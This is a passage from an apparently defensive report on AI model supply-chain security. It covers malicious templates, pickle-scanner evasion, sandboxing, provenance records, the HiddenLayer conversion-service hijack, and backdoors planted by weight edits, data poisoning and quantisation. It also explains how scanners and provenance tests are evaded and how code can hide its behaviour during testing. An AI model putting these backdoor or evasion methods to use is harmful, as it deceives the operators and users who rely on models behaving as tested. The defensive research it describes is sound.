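Five is also a minimum, because the scan covered only public repositories on one hub. An automated search for suspicious commands could also easily miss a template that does harm without containing one, for example by adding an instruction to recommend a particular product.

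Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama on 29 November, with 173 recorded downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, by matching the digest in Ollama's manifest to the one in Düzgün's analysis. Operators can also search their own caches by digest, but only for files that somebody has already identified as harmful.

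Düzgün also published gguf-radar, an open-source tool that looks for suspicious templates and extra bytes. A GGUF file's header determines where its last tensor should end, so comparing that position with the file's actual length reveals any extra bytes without running the model. The tool can also write a clean copy with the same weights, but the copy has a new digest, so the operator has to pin and sign it again. ThreatRoundup suggests avoiding the file's template altogether by starting the server with one that staff have reviewed and stored separately.

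### How scanners work, and what they miss

Static scanners inspect a file without loading it. A general antivirus program compares the file with patterns from known malware. A pickle scanner reads the file's operations and reports which functions it would look up when loaded. Hugging Face runs both kinds on uploaded files, along with scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

A pickle scanner can look for functions that its developers consider dangerous, but it will miss any they forgot to list. It can instead accept only functions they consider safe. Fickling, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, takes this second approach by comparing a file's imports with a list of trusted machine-learning libraries. This method also rejects harmless models that use a library missing from the list.

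Attackers also exploit differences in how scanners and loaders read the same file. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two models containing code that gave an attacker remote control of the host. The models' pickle files were deliberately broken partway through. A loader carries out operations in order, so it would run the harmful function before reaching the broken part. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, reported an error at the broken part but didn't flag the function.

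The models also used a different type of compression from PyTorch's standard one. ReversingLabs thought this was probably why Picklescan hadn't marked them as unsafe. The compression also prevented PyTorch's usual loading function from opening them, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way. They apparently stayed on the hub for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner's handling of broken files.

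Düzgün reports that antivirus programs also missed the Mir2k files. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes found nothing. In the other, compression had removed the patterns scanners use to recognise programs.

Scanner developers usually add new rules after an attack becomes public. When researchers disclosed the Keras flaw CVE-2025-1550, Protect AI added a rule for it. Digregorio and colleagues note that other scanners on Hugging Face still missed examples of the same attack weeks later.

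False alarms are a problem too. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Most of these issues are unlikely to be attacks, because a scanner may flag any model whose format or components could be misused. For example, Digregorio and colleagues say scanners can flag harmless Keras models just because they contain Lambda layers.

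Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms on a large hub. Suppose a scanner catches every attack and wrongly flags one harmless model in 1,000. On a hub with 3.27 million repositories, five of them malicious, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms. Automatically blocking every flagged model would anger thousands of publishers, which helps explain why hubs often show a warning instead. For a company that approves 20 models a year, the same scanner would raise a false alarm about once every 50 years.

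PickleBall is stricter. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which operations a legitimate model from that library would need, and blocks everything else while the file loads. This can stop a previously unknown attack. However, Digregorio and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate above 20%, so the company with 20 models would have to investigate at least four harmless ones a year. PickleBall also works only with pickle files and only during loading.

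Hubs and operators still benefit from scanning, because it takes little effort and stops attackers who reuse known methods. A warning is a good reason to examine a file, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the file is safe.

### Watching what a model does

Another approach is to load the model and monitor its system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, contact another machine or start a second program. An attacker can disguise code inside a file in many ways, but to steal a password, the code eventually has to read it and send it somewhere.

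In their 2026 paper, Digregorio and colleagues use this idea in a system called MOAT. It divides the use of a model into loading, inference and training, and defines which actions to expect in each phase. During loading, for example, reading the model file is expected, but connecting to an unknown server would be suspicious. Because MOAT checks effects, it doesn't need separate rules for pickle, Keras and other formats.

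Researchers tested RE-MOAT, one version of a detection tool, on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks. They also compared it with other tools on 334 models from an earlier dataset. It missed no attacks, and they observed no false alarms.

These results are better than the scanners', but the evidence about missed attacks is weaker than the number of models suggests. Of the 31 attacks, 23 came from eight published flaws, so many were variations on the same methods. The researchers also planned to release their code only after peer review, so others could not yet repeat the tests. The system watches for attacks on the host, so it would miss a template that makes the model print a harmful command, which causes no unusual system calls on the server.

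A program can also hide malicious behavior during a test. The ollie program checks whether it is running in a test environment, and a malicious model could do the same or wait until a certain date to act. A short trial run can therefore miss an attack that continuous monitoring would detect.

### Loading in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. Unlike a scanner, it doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it reduces the damage from any code that runs inside it. A company can use one to convert an untrusted pickle file before any inference host receives it:

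1. Staff download a pinned commit and copy it into a container with no network connection, passwords or access tokens.
2. A program in the container loads the pickle file with PyTorch's restricted loader and saves the weights as safetensors.
3. Staff copy out the safetensors files and delete the container.
4. They review the configuration and template separately, then record new digests for the complete model.

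If the pickle file runs harmful code during step 2, there is nothing for it to steal and it can't send anything out. The code could still write altered weights, so the conversion protects the host but doesn't show that the model behaves as expected. The new files also no longer match the publisher's digests or signature, so staff have to check the pickle file against these before converting it.

A model that needs its own Python code is harder to contain, because the code has to run on the inference host for as long as the model is in use. The host needs a network connection to receive requests, and the code can read every request. An operator can still limit what else the code can reach. The program in the JFrog case looked for secrets in the container's environment settings and for the token that gives a pod access to Kubernetes. The operator can run the pod without this token if the pod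 doesn't need it, keep other secrets out of the container, and block outgoing connections.

Isolation can fail, since containers on the same machine share an operating system and a flaw in it can let a program escape. Virtual machines separate programs more strongly but take more work to set up, especially with GPUs. For a popular architecture, the operator can usually avoid the risk by choosing a safetensors copy and leaving "trust_remote_code" off. Custom code is worth the risk only when no equivalent model runs without it.

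## Where the weights came from, through copies and conversions

The safetensors or GGUF copy of a model that an operator wants often comes from someone other than the developer. Suppose a stranger uploads a file called Llama-3.3-70B-Q4.gguf, signs it and describes it as a compressed copy of Meta's model. A matching digest establishes integrity, meaning that the host has the bytes the stranger uploaded. The signature establishes authorship only in the sense that the stranger vouched for those bytes. Neither establishes provenance, which is the inputs and process that produced the file. The weights could come from Meta's model, an altered version of it or another model.

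CoSAI ends every provenance claim with the words "as attested by identity A", because each claim is somebody's statement about the past. A host usually can't confirm such a statement by looking at the file.

### A base model, three changes and a second upload

Suppose a company publishes and signs a base model. One developer fine-tunes it, and another merges the result with a different fine-tuned model by averaging the corresponding weights. A third person converts the merged model to 4-bit GGUF, and a stranger uploads that file again under a new account.

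The table shows four invented weights at each of these steps. The last column gives the result of applying the earlier toy hash function (square the number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 97) to the first weight with its decimal point removed.

| Step | Four of the weights | Toy digest |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.45, −0.31, 0.08, 0.75 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46, −0.30, 0.05, 0.74 | 80 |
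| Merging with a model that has 0.40, −0.38, 0.11, 0.66 | 0.43, −0.34, 0.08, 0.70 | 7 |
| Conversion to 4 bits | 4, −3, 1, 7 (each times 0.1) | 17 |
| Second upload | 4, −3, 1, 7 (each times 0.1) | 17 |

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the converter stores each weight as a small whole number and keeps a shared scale. With the scale of 0.1 used here, 0.43 and 0.38 both become 4, so nobody can recover the merged weights from the GGUF file.

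The company's signature covers only the base model, so it doesn't match any later file, even if everyone in the chain was honest. CoSAI therefore advises anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model to sign the new version.

The second upload is different because an exact copy keeps its digest. If the person who converted the model signed the GGUF file, an operator can check the stranger's copy against that signature. But GGUF stores the chat template inside the model file, so if the stranger edits even one word of the template, the signature no longer matches. The stranger can then sign the edited file, which gives the operator a valid signature from someone who may know nothing about the earlier steps.

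On Hugging Face, a model's description can name its parent model in a "base_model" field. The entry is the uploader's own claim, and an uploader can carelessly leave it empty or dishonestly enter the name of a famous model.

Researchers still rely on the field because they have no better record. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a way of finding a model's ancestors and treats uploaders' declarations as its most reliable ground truth. If an uploader named the wrong parent, the study would count a correct answer as an error.

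### Signed records of each step

A better record connects each file to the one before it by digest. in-toto is a framework for making such records. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is the name and digest of a file, and a predicate, which is a claim about that file. For the GGUF conversion, the statement could contain:

- the digest of the GGUF file
- the digest of the merged model that went into the converter
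- the converter's version and settings
- the identity of the service that ran the conversion and signed the statement.

To trace the file, a verifier hashes it, finds the statement with that digest and checks the signature. The statement includes the merged model's digest, which the verifier uses to find the statement about the merge. The merged model has two parents, so the verifier then traces each one separately. If either parent has no statement, the verifier can't trace that parent any further back.

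*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that in-toto also lets a project's owner specify who may carry out each step and in what order. A verifier can then reject a model if the wrong party converted it or someone skipped a required test.

A statement is more trustworthy if it is harder to fake. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF framework, grades software builds by how hard their provenance records are to fake. At build level 1, a provenance record exists, but the developer may have written it on a laptop. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the code it runs for users. Spoczynski and colleagues report that software vendors are adopting SLSA and that some developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning.

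An AI bill of materials lists a model's components and software dependencies, along with descriptive information such as the model's licence. It is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find that a dataset contains poisoned examples, a company can search its bills of materials for every model that used it. The search will miss models whose makers left the dataset off the list.

### Atlas: records from trusted hardware

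Atlas is a prototype from Intel Labs that creates provenance records automatically. It runs each step in a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated machine described earlier for remote attestation. For a fine-tuning job, it works like this:

1. A program beside the job, called the attestation client, hashes the base model and the dataset and has a verification service check them.
2. The job runs inside the trusted execution environment, which measures the hardware, firmware and software.
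3. The client hashes the finished model. It then signs a record of the inputs, the output and the measurements with a key that the trusted hardware generated.
4. The client includes the hash of each input's own record in the new one, so nobody can later replace an old record without breaking the link.
5. The client adds the record to a transparency log, which also contains the expected digests of models and software.

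A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the digests with the expected ones. It then checks that the approved software ran in genuine trusted hardware. Finally, it follows the links back through as many steps as its policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas for cases where the training service, the hub or the model's producer may be dishonest. They assume the log's operator and the verifiers are honest and the hardware has no known flaws. They exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from things like a chip's timing.

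| Record | What a verifier learns | Whom the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| "base_model" field | Which parent the uploader claims | The uploader |
| in-toto statement at SLSA level 2 or 3 | Which inputs and process a build service recorded for this exact file | The build service, and whoever made the inputs |
| AI bill of materials | Which components its author listed | The author, for both accuracy and completeness |
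| Atlas record | Which inputs, software and hardware produced this exact file | The hardware maker, the log's operator, whoever set the expected digests, and whoever made the first inputs |

Atlas makes a false record much harder to produce, but an accurate record can still describe a bad model. If a producer poisons a dataset before Atlas first measures it, the record will correctly show that the model came from that dataset. Every method in the table has this limitation.

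The evidence for Atlas is also preliminary. The researchers tried it on two small models, BERT (an early language model) and a model that ranks search results. They report that it added less than 8% to training time and that saving earlier results cut verification time by up to half. In their security analysis, they explain why the design should stop various attacks but don't describe any attacks on the prototype.

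The prototype's trusted hardware was an Intel processor, while developers train large models mainly on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge a gap in support for attesting GPUs. NVIDIA's newer GPUs can produce their own signed reports, which should narrow that gap. A training run across thousands of GPUs would still be a much harder test than either case study.

### Repeating a conversion and comparing digests

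An operator can sometimes check a conversion without relying on anyone's record of it. A conversion to GGUF is mostly fixed arithmetic, so the same program should turn the same input into the same file every time. The operator goes through three steps:

1. Download the original model and verify its developer's signature.
2. Run the same version of the converter with the same settings.
3. Compare the digest of the result with the digest of the stranger's file.

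If the operator repeats the conversion and the result matches the stranger's file, that file is what an honest conversion would produce, and it doesn't matter who uploaded it. The operator still has to trust the conversion software, because a malicious converter would make the same harmful change both times.

A mismatch is much less informative, because the digests can differ even if nobody tampered with the weights. A newer version of the converter may round differently or write different metadata. Some quantisation methods use sample text to decide which weights need the most precision, and the uploader may not have published that text. The uploader may also have corrected the chat template.

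The operator can then compare the weights with the originals. If the conversion only changed the file format, every number should be identical. This check would show whether the single-file copy of Llama 3.3 mentioned at the start matches the original. For a 4-bit file, the operator can repeat the rounding and look for blocks of weights that differ. Even a faithful 4-bit copy may not behave like the original, since some attacks take effect only after quantisation.

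The other steps in the chain are harder to repeat. A merge can be repeated if its maker published the exact inputs and settings. Fine-tuning usually can't be, because it involves random choices and because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The operator would also need the training data.

Anyone who repeats a conversion to check a stranger's file ends up with a trustworthy copy of their own and doesn't need the stranger's. For a single operator with enough memory and disk space, it is therefore simpler to convert the signed original than to investigate someone else's file. Repeating conversions as a check makes more sense for a hub or research group that can publish the results for thousands of users.

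### How HiddenLayer took over a conversion service

On 21 February 2024, HiddenLayer published an attack on a Hugging Face service that converted pickle-based PyTorch files to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including somebody else's. The service then loaded the model, converted it and used SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account, to open a pull request adding the new file.

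HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the conversion service, which was meant to make models safe, loaded files with PyTorch's ordinary loading function and no restrictions. A malicious model could therefore run code inside the service.

The researchers built such a model and tried it on a local copy of the service. Their code ran, but the conversion failed because the converted file's size differed from the original's by more than 1%. They then changed their code to replace the function that compared the sizes. After that, the model also passed through the real service, which opened a pull request as usual. A check inside a process gives no protection once an attacker's code is running in the same process.

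The bot's access token was in the service's environment settings, where the attacker's code could read it. The researchers confirmed that the code could also contact an outside server. An attacker could have sent the token out and used it to propose altered models to any repository on the hub, posing as a bot that owners trusted. SLSA level 3 addresses this kind of mistake by keeping a build service's signing key away from its users' code.

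HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and found that changes made by one user's code remained after the page was reloaded. An attacker could probably have altered every model that other people converted afterwards on the real service. The researchers say they stopped once they had confirmed the problem and didn't leak the token.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft. Those that had accepted the bot's changes had a total of 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. These figures measure how many people an attack could have reached. HiddenLayer raised the possibility that someone had already compromised the service, but gave no evidence of an altered model.

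HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, though its report records no reply. Hugging Face's later code for the service loads files in PyTorch's restricted mode. After saving the safetensors file, the code reads it back, compares every tensor with the original, and stops if any number differs. This comparison can catch a faulty conversion, but it runs in the same process as the loader, so it would be no more reliable than the old size check if an attacker got past the restricted mode, as the PyTorch flaw disclosed in 2025 allowed.

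Owners who accepted the bot's changes before the fix can check them in the same way, by loading the old PyTorch file in a sandbox and comparing its weights with those in the safetensors file.

### How far flawed models spread

Finding every model that descends from a flawed one is difficult without reliable records. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, the October 2026 study cited earlier, tried to do this for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026. The scanner flagged them for code that could run on loading, unsafe operations that could run during use, or backdoors built into a model's structure. The researchers used "base_model" declarations to find each model's parents and children. They also searched GitHub and Hugging Face's hosted applications for references to the flagged models.

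| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| As the declared parent of another model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, with 22,963 downloads |
| In public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| In applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

By this measure, flagged models spread much further through code that uses them than through models derived from them. Four parent models accounted for 206 of the 419 derived models, and one of those parents, the image-recognition model YOLO11, accounted for 100.

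Of the 419 derived models, 43 (about 10%) were flagged themselves. The 16,977 flagged models amount to only about 1.2% of the 1.4 million repositories that Protect AI had scanned by April 2025, so models derived from flagged ones seem to have problems unusually often. They may inherit these problems, or people who build on a PyTorch file may tend to save their own work in the same format.

For example, the text classifier mentioned earlier, with over 655,000 downloads, had 24 declared children, and only four had switched to safetensors. Scans of several children produced warnings about pickle, but most of the 24 had not been scanned, so the number flagged is probably too low.

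According to the study, the flaw may have spread to these models, which is possible but needs more evidence. Fine-tuning normally loads the parent's weights and writes them to a new file, without copying any harmful code from the parent's pickle. The person who fine-tunes the model is most at risk, because the code runs on their machine when the parent loads. A backdoor in the parent's structure is more likely to reach the fine-tuned models, because they usually keep that structure.

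Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most of these models therefore either acquired a problem their parent didn't have or had a parent whose problem the scanner missed.

The study also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model and classified 553 of them as vulnerable. This probably overstates the danger to an up-to-date host, because the researchers counted PyTorch code as vulnerable if it didn't set the "weights_only" option, which recent versions of PyTorch turn on by default.

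All the figures for derived models depend on what uploaders declared, so they leave out undeclared copies. Those copies may well matter most, since someone who deliberately spreads a harmful model has no reason to name its parent.

### Testing descent from the weights

Weights can give evidence of their origin even when nobody kept a record. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own set of weights. Training starts from random weights, so the units have no natural order, and the first unit in one model has no particular connection to the first unit in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves each unit in its place.

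*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models were trained independently. The test compares every unit in one model with every unit in the other, finds the best overall pairing, and measures how closely that pairing follows the units' original order. With ten units, two unrelated models would produce the same order about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have so many units that strong agreement by chance is practically impossible.

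The test gives an exact p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would agree at least this closely. The tester can therefore choose the rate of false alarms. With a threshold of 0.01, the test will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs as connected.

The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with Llama 2's structure, and the test found all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

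Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. If the weights that lead into and out of each unit move with it, the model gives the same answers, but the order the test relies on is gone. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that matches up the units and then measures how similar the matched units are. It gave values close to zero for all the related pairs of models they tried, even when they retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Its results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs in the experiment, but they aren't exact p-values, so the tester has less assurance about false alarms.

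A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether both came from a third. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Both tests treat the new model as independent, even if it has learned to behave like the existing one, because it starts from its own random weights.

### Testing descent from the answers

These tests need the weights of both models. For a model behind an API, an auditor can only compare answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends prompts to a model and to its suspected parent and checks whether their answers are unusually similar. On more than 600 Hugging Face models, 90–95% of the connections the method reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real connections (recall).

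These error rates are acceptable for checking one suspicion, but not for searching a hub. Suppose the test has 85% recall and 92% precision in a trial of 100 related and 100 unrelated pairs. It would identify 85 of the related pairs and wrongly flag about seven of the unrelated ones. At that rate, an auditor who compared one model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would get about 70 false alarms. The models in the study also had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a model with 70 billion.

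An operator with the stranger's GGUF file is better off testing the weights. The operator can expand the 4-bit numbers and compare them with Meta's original. Rounding keeps the units in order, so the comparison should still show whether the weights descend from Llama. But if the stranger trained a backdoor into genuine Llama weights, the altered weights will pass the test because they do descend from Llama.

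## Correct files with harmful behaviour

An operator can confirm a model's name, bytes, signer, version and origin and still serve a model that someone has sabotaged. The publisher's signature can show that nobody has altered the files since they were signed, but not that the model was safe at that point.

### Why a valid signature doesn't make a model safe

Written out in full, this argument has five premises:

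1. The files on the host match the signed list of digests.
2. The signature belongs to the publisher the operator has in mind.
3. The publisher meant to release a harmless model.
4. The model behaves as the publisher meant it to.
5. The host runs the model in the form that the publisher signed.

Digests and signatures can establish the first two but give no evidence for the other three, because they show only that the files have not changed since signing. The harm may already have been in the files by then. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) states that a checksum supplied with a malicious model "does not establish benign behavior".

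The table shows three ways to give a model harmful behaviour without putting any harmful code in its files.

| Route | How the behaviour gets in | What an operator's checks find |
|---|---|---|
| Editing after release | Someone changes a few weights in a published model and uploads the result | The digest differs from the original's, but the editor can sign the new files |
| Poisoned training data | An outsider gets harmful examples into the data of an honest developer | Nothing wrong, because the developer signs the affected model in good faith |
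| Quantisation | A dishonest publisher releases a model that becomes harmful when somebody else compresses it | A valid signature on the original and a faithful conversion |

### A definition of a backdoor

A backdoored model gives the same output as a clean model unless the input contains a trigger. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model gives whatever output the attacker has chosen.

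*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this definition for language models, where the output is a set of probabilities for possible replies. Real backdoors fit the definition only approximately, so researchers measure how often the trigger produces the attacker's behaviour and how often that behaviour appears without the trigger.

Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor of this kind. If one in a million ordinary prompts contains the trigger, an operator who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The attacker knows the trigger and can send it at any time.

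Trying every possible trigger is impractical too. Llama 3.3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 2.1 quadrillion three-token sequences, and the operator doesn't know how long the trigger is. Comparing f with g would be easier, but if the developer's training data was already poisoned, nobody has a clean version to compare against.

### PoisonGPT and smaller edits

In July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* how someone could edit a published model to spread a false statement. They worked at Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where models came from. They edited GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, using a published method called Rank-One Model Editing. The method can change one fact by adding the product of a single column and a single row of numbers to a weight matrix.

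The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the Moon, but it answered other questions normally. The trigger was the subject of the question rather than a secret phrase. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to a Motherboard report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done.

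Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. This result is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a test of toxic language would probably miss a false answer about the Moon landing whatever method the attacker used. A history quiz might have revealed it, but no operator can write a question for every fact that someone might change.

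An operator who checked the model against EleutherAI's own digests would have detected the edit immediately. The demonstration therefore shows the danger of taking a model from the wrong account more clearly than it shows any weakness in digests or signatures.

In later work, Tanveer changed only about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters, or roughly 0.0002%. The edit took 332 seconds on the hardware used. The altered model produced a chosen marker word when its input contained the trigger. On eight reference prompts without the trigger, its most likely next token always matched the original model's.

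Tanveer also measured the KL divergence between the models, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. It averaged 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 trained in the same way but with different random choices had a divergence of 0.0566, about 3,770 times as much. GPT-2 is a different model, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of normal variation.

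Eight prompts are too few to show that the altered Phi-2 behaves normally in general. The procedure also worked less well on GPT-2, where the edit produced a divergence of 0.926, far above Tanveer's limit of 0.01 for a well-hidden change. Even a tiny edit changes the file's digest, so such an edit is dangerous mainly when the operator expects the file to differ from the original, as with a fine-tuned model.

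### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can poison training data without uploading anything to a hub. The developer collects the attacker's text from the public web, trains on it and publishes the resulting model with a valid signature.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

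The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

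The researchers tested each model by adding the trigger to 300 prompts and measuring the increase in perplexity, or how unpredictable the generated text became. They counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at the end of training for every model size.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the effect had depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

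The number of poisoned examples mattered most in other experiments too. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could put a dangerous backdoor into a current commercial model. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, because it is easy to measure. More complex behaviour may need more examples. The attacker's documents also have to get past any filters the developer uses.

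The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors after the first stage of training, so their study doesn't settle the question either.

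### Harm that appears after quantisation

Many operators run quantised models. In the earlier 4-bit example, rounding turns any weight between 0.35 and 0.45 into 4. Two models can therefore differ in every weight and still produce the same 4-bit file. An attacker can exploit this by making a full-precision model that behaves well but becomes harmful when quantised.

In 2024 Egashira and other researchers demonstrated this for formats with simple rounding. In the common GGUF formats, the converter chooses the scale by minimising the rounding error over a block of weights, so an attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the result. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that approximate limits are enough for the attack to work.

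They made three altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each meant to produce a different kind of harm. The table gives the results for Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format.

| Measure | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, 4-bit GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code answers with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

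In full precision, the first altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful operator might have preferred it. The McDonald's model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 65.6 to 64.7 after quantisation. The researchers also built a model that targeted nine GGUF formats at once. In full precision, all of its code was free of detected flaws, but after quantisation the share fell to between 11.3% and 44.4%, depending on the format.

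Operators cannot detect this attack by repeating the conversion, which is otherwise the best check on a converted model. The digests will match because the uploader converted the model honestly. The 4-bit file is still harmful, because the publisher designed the original to become harmful when converted.

The researchers tested the attack only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and it did not always work. When they tried it on Qwen2.5 1.5B with two other quantisation methods, HQQ and GPTQ, the model mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to transfer, and with HQQ only 13.0% of the code was free of detected flaws.

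One defence is to add small random numbers to the weights before quantising them, which moves many weights to a different rounded value. For Llama 3.1 8B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 restored the original level of code security, while ten times as much made the model noticeably worse. Qwen2.5 3B needed the larger amount, so an operator has to find the right amount for each model.

It is simpler to test the quantised file that the host will run. The behaviour in these experiments needed no trigger in the prompt, so an ordinary test of code security could have found the insecure code. The same test on the full-precision model would have wrongly suggested that the quantised file was safe.

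### What cryptographers have proved about undetectable backdoors

Better tests can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Its results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, such as sorting loan applications into those to approve and those to reject.

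In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. The key lets the trainer change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. The definition has two versions, depending on whether the algorithm can only send inputs to the classifier or can also examine its weights.

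The proof for the case where the buyer can only test the classifier applies to any classifier. It assumes, as nearly all modern cryptography does, that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions. The trainer adds a program that checks for a digital signature hidden in the input.

The toy signature scheme from earlier shows how this works. Suppose a bank's loan classifier has a hidden check that cubes the last three digits of the requested amount and divides the result by 187. If the remainder equals a digest of the rest of the application, the classifier approves the loan. For an application with the digest 95, an amount ending in 105 would get the loan approved. The trainer can use the private key to calculate this ending, and can sell that service to customers.

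With a real signature scheme, the bank could test applications for centuries without finding one that triggers the backdoor. If its staff examined the classifier's code, they might notice the added check, but they couldn't work out which applications would trigger the backdoor.

The stronger proof holds even when the buyer has all the weights and the training data, but only for particular simple networks. One kind, called random Fourier features, has a single layer of cosine functions with random, fixed weights, and training adjusts only the output. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems about lattices, on which some newer cryptography relies, are hard to solve. The researchers proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, another common type, using a different assumption.

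In the Fourier case, the trainer can run the correct algorithm on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers. A provenance record that covered the code and data but not the source of randomness would look normal.

There are several reasons why these proofs don't transfer directly to every language model:

- Training a language model changes the weights in all its layers many times, whereas the random layer in the stronger proof stays fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive such training.
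- The definitions involve small numerical changes to a classifier's input. A language model receives separate tokens and generates long texts.
- The proof for any classifier relies on an added signature check. An attacker would have to fit this check into the standard architecture that the host's software loads. The researchers show that a small neural network can perform some signature checks, so this may be possible, but they don't claim that it would stay hidden from someone who examined the weights.

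The proofs also show only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues think statistical methods would probably expose backdoors made by poisoning data. A scanner can therefore be useful against ordinary attacks, even though no scanner can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

Another option is to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a classifier's answers over slightly altered inputs, but it fails if the attacker's changes are larger than the defender expects. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this approach by Goldwasser and different colleagues.

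### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs only a model's files. It doesn't require the operator to know the trigger, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text. Backdoored models often repeat pieces of the data that created the backdoor, including the trigger.
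2. It searches these outputs for recurring pieces of text.
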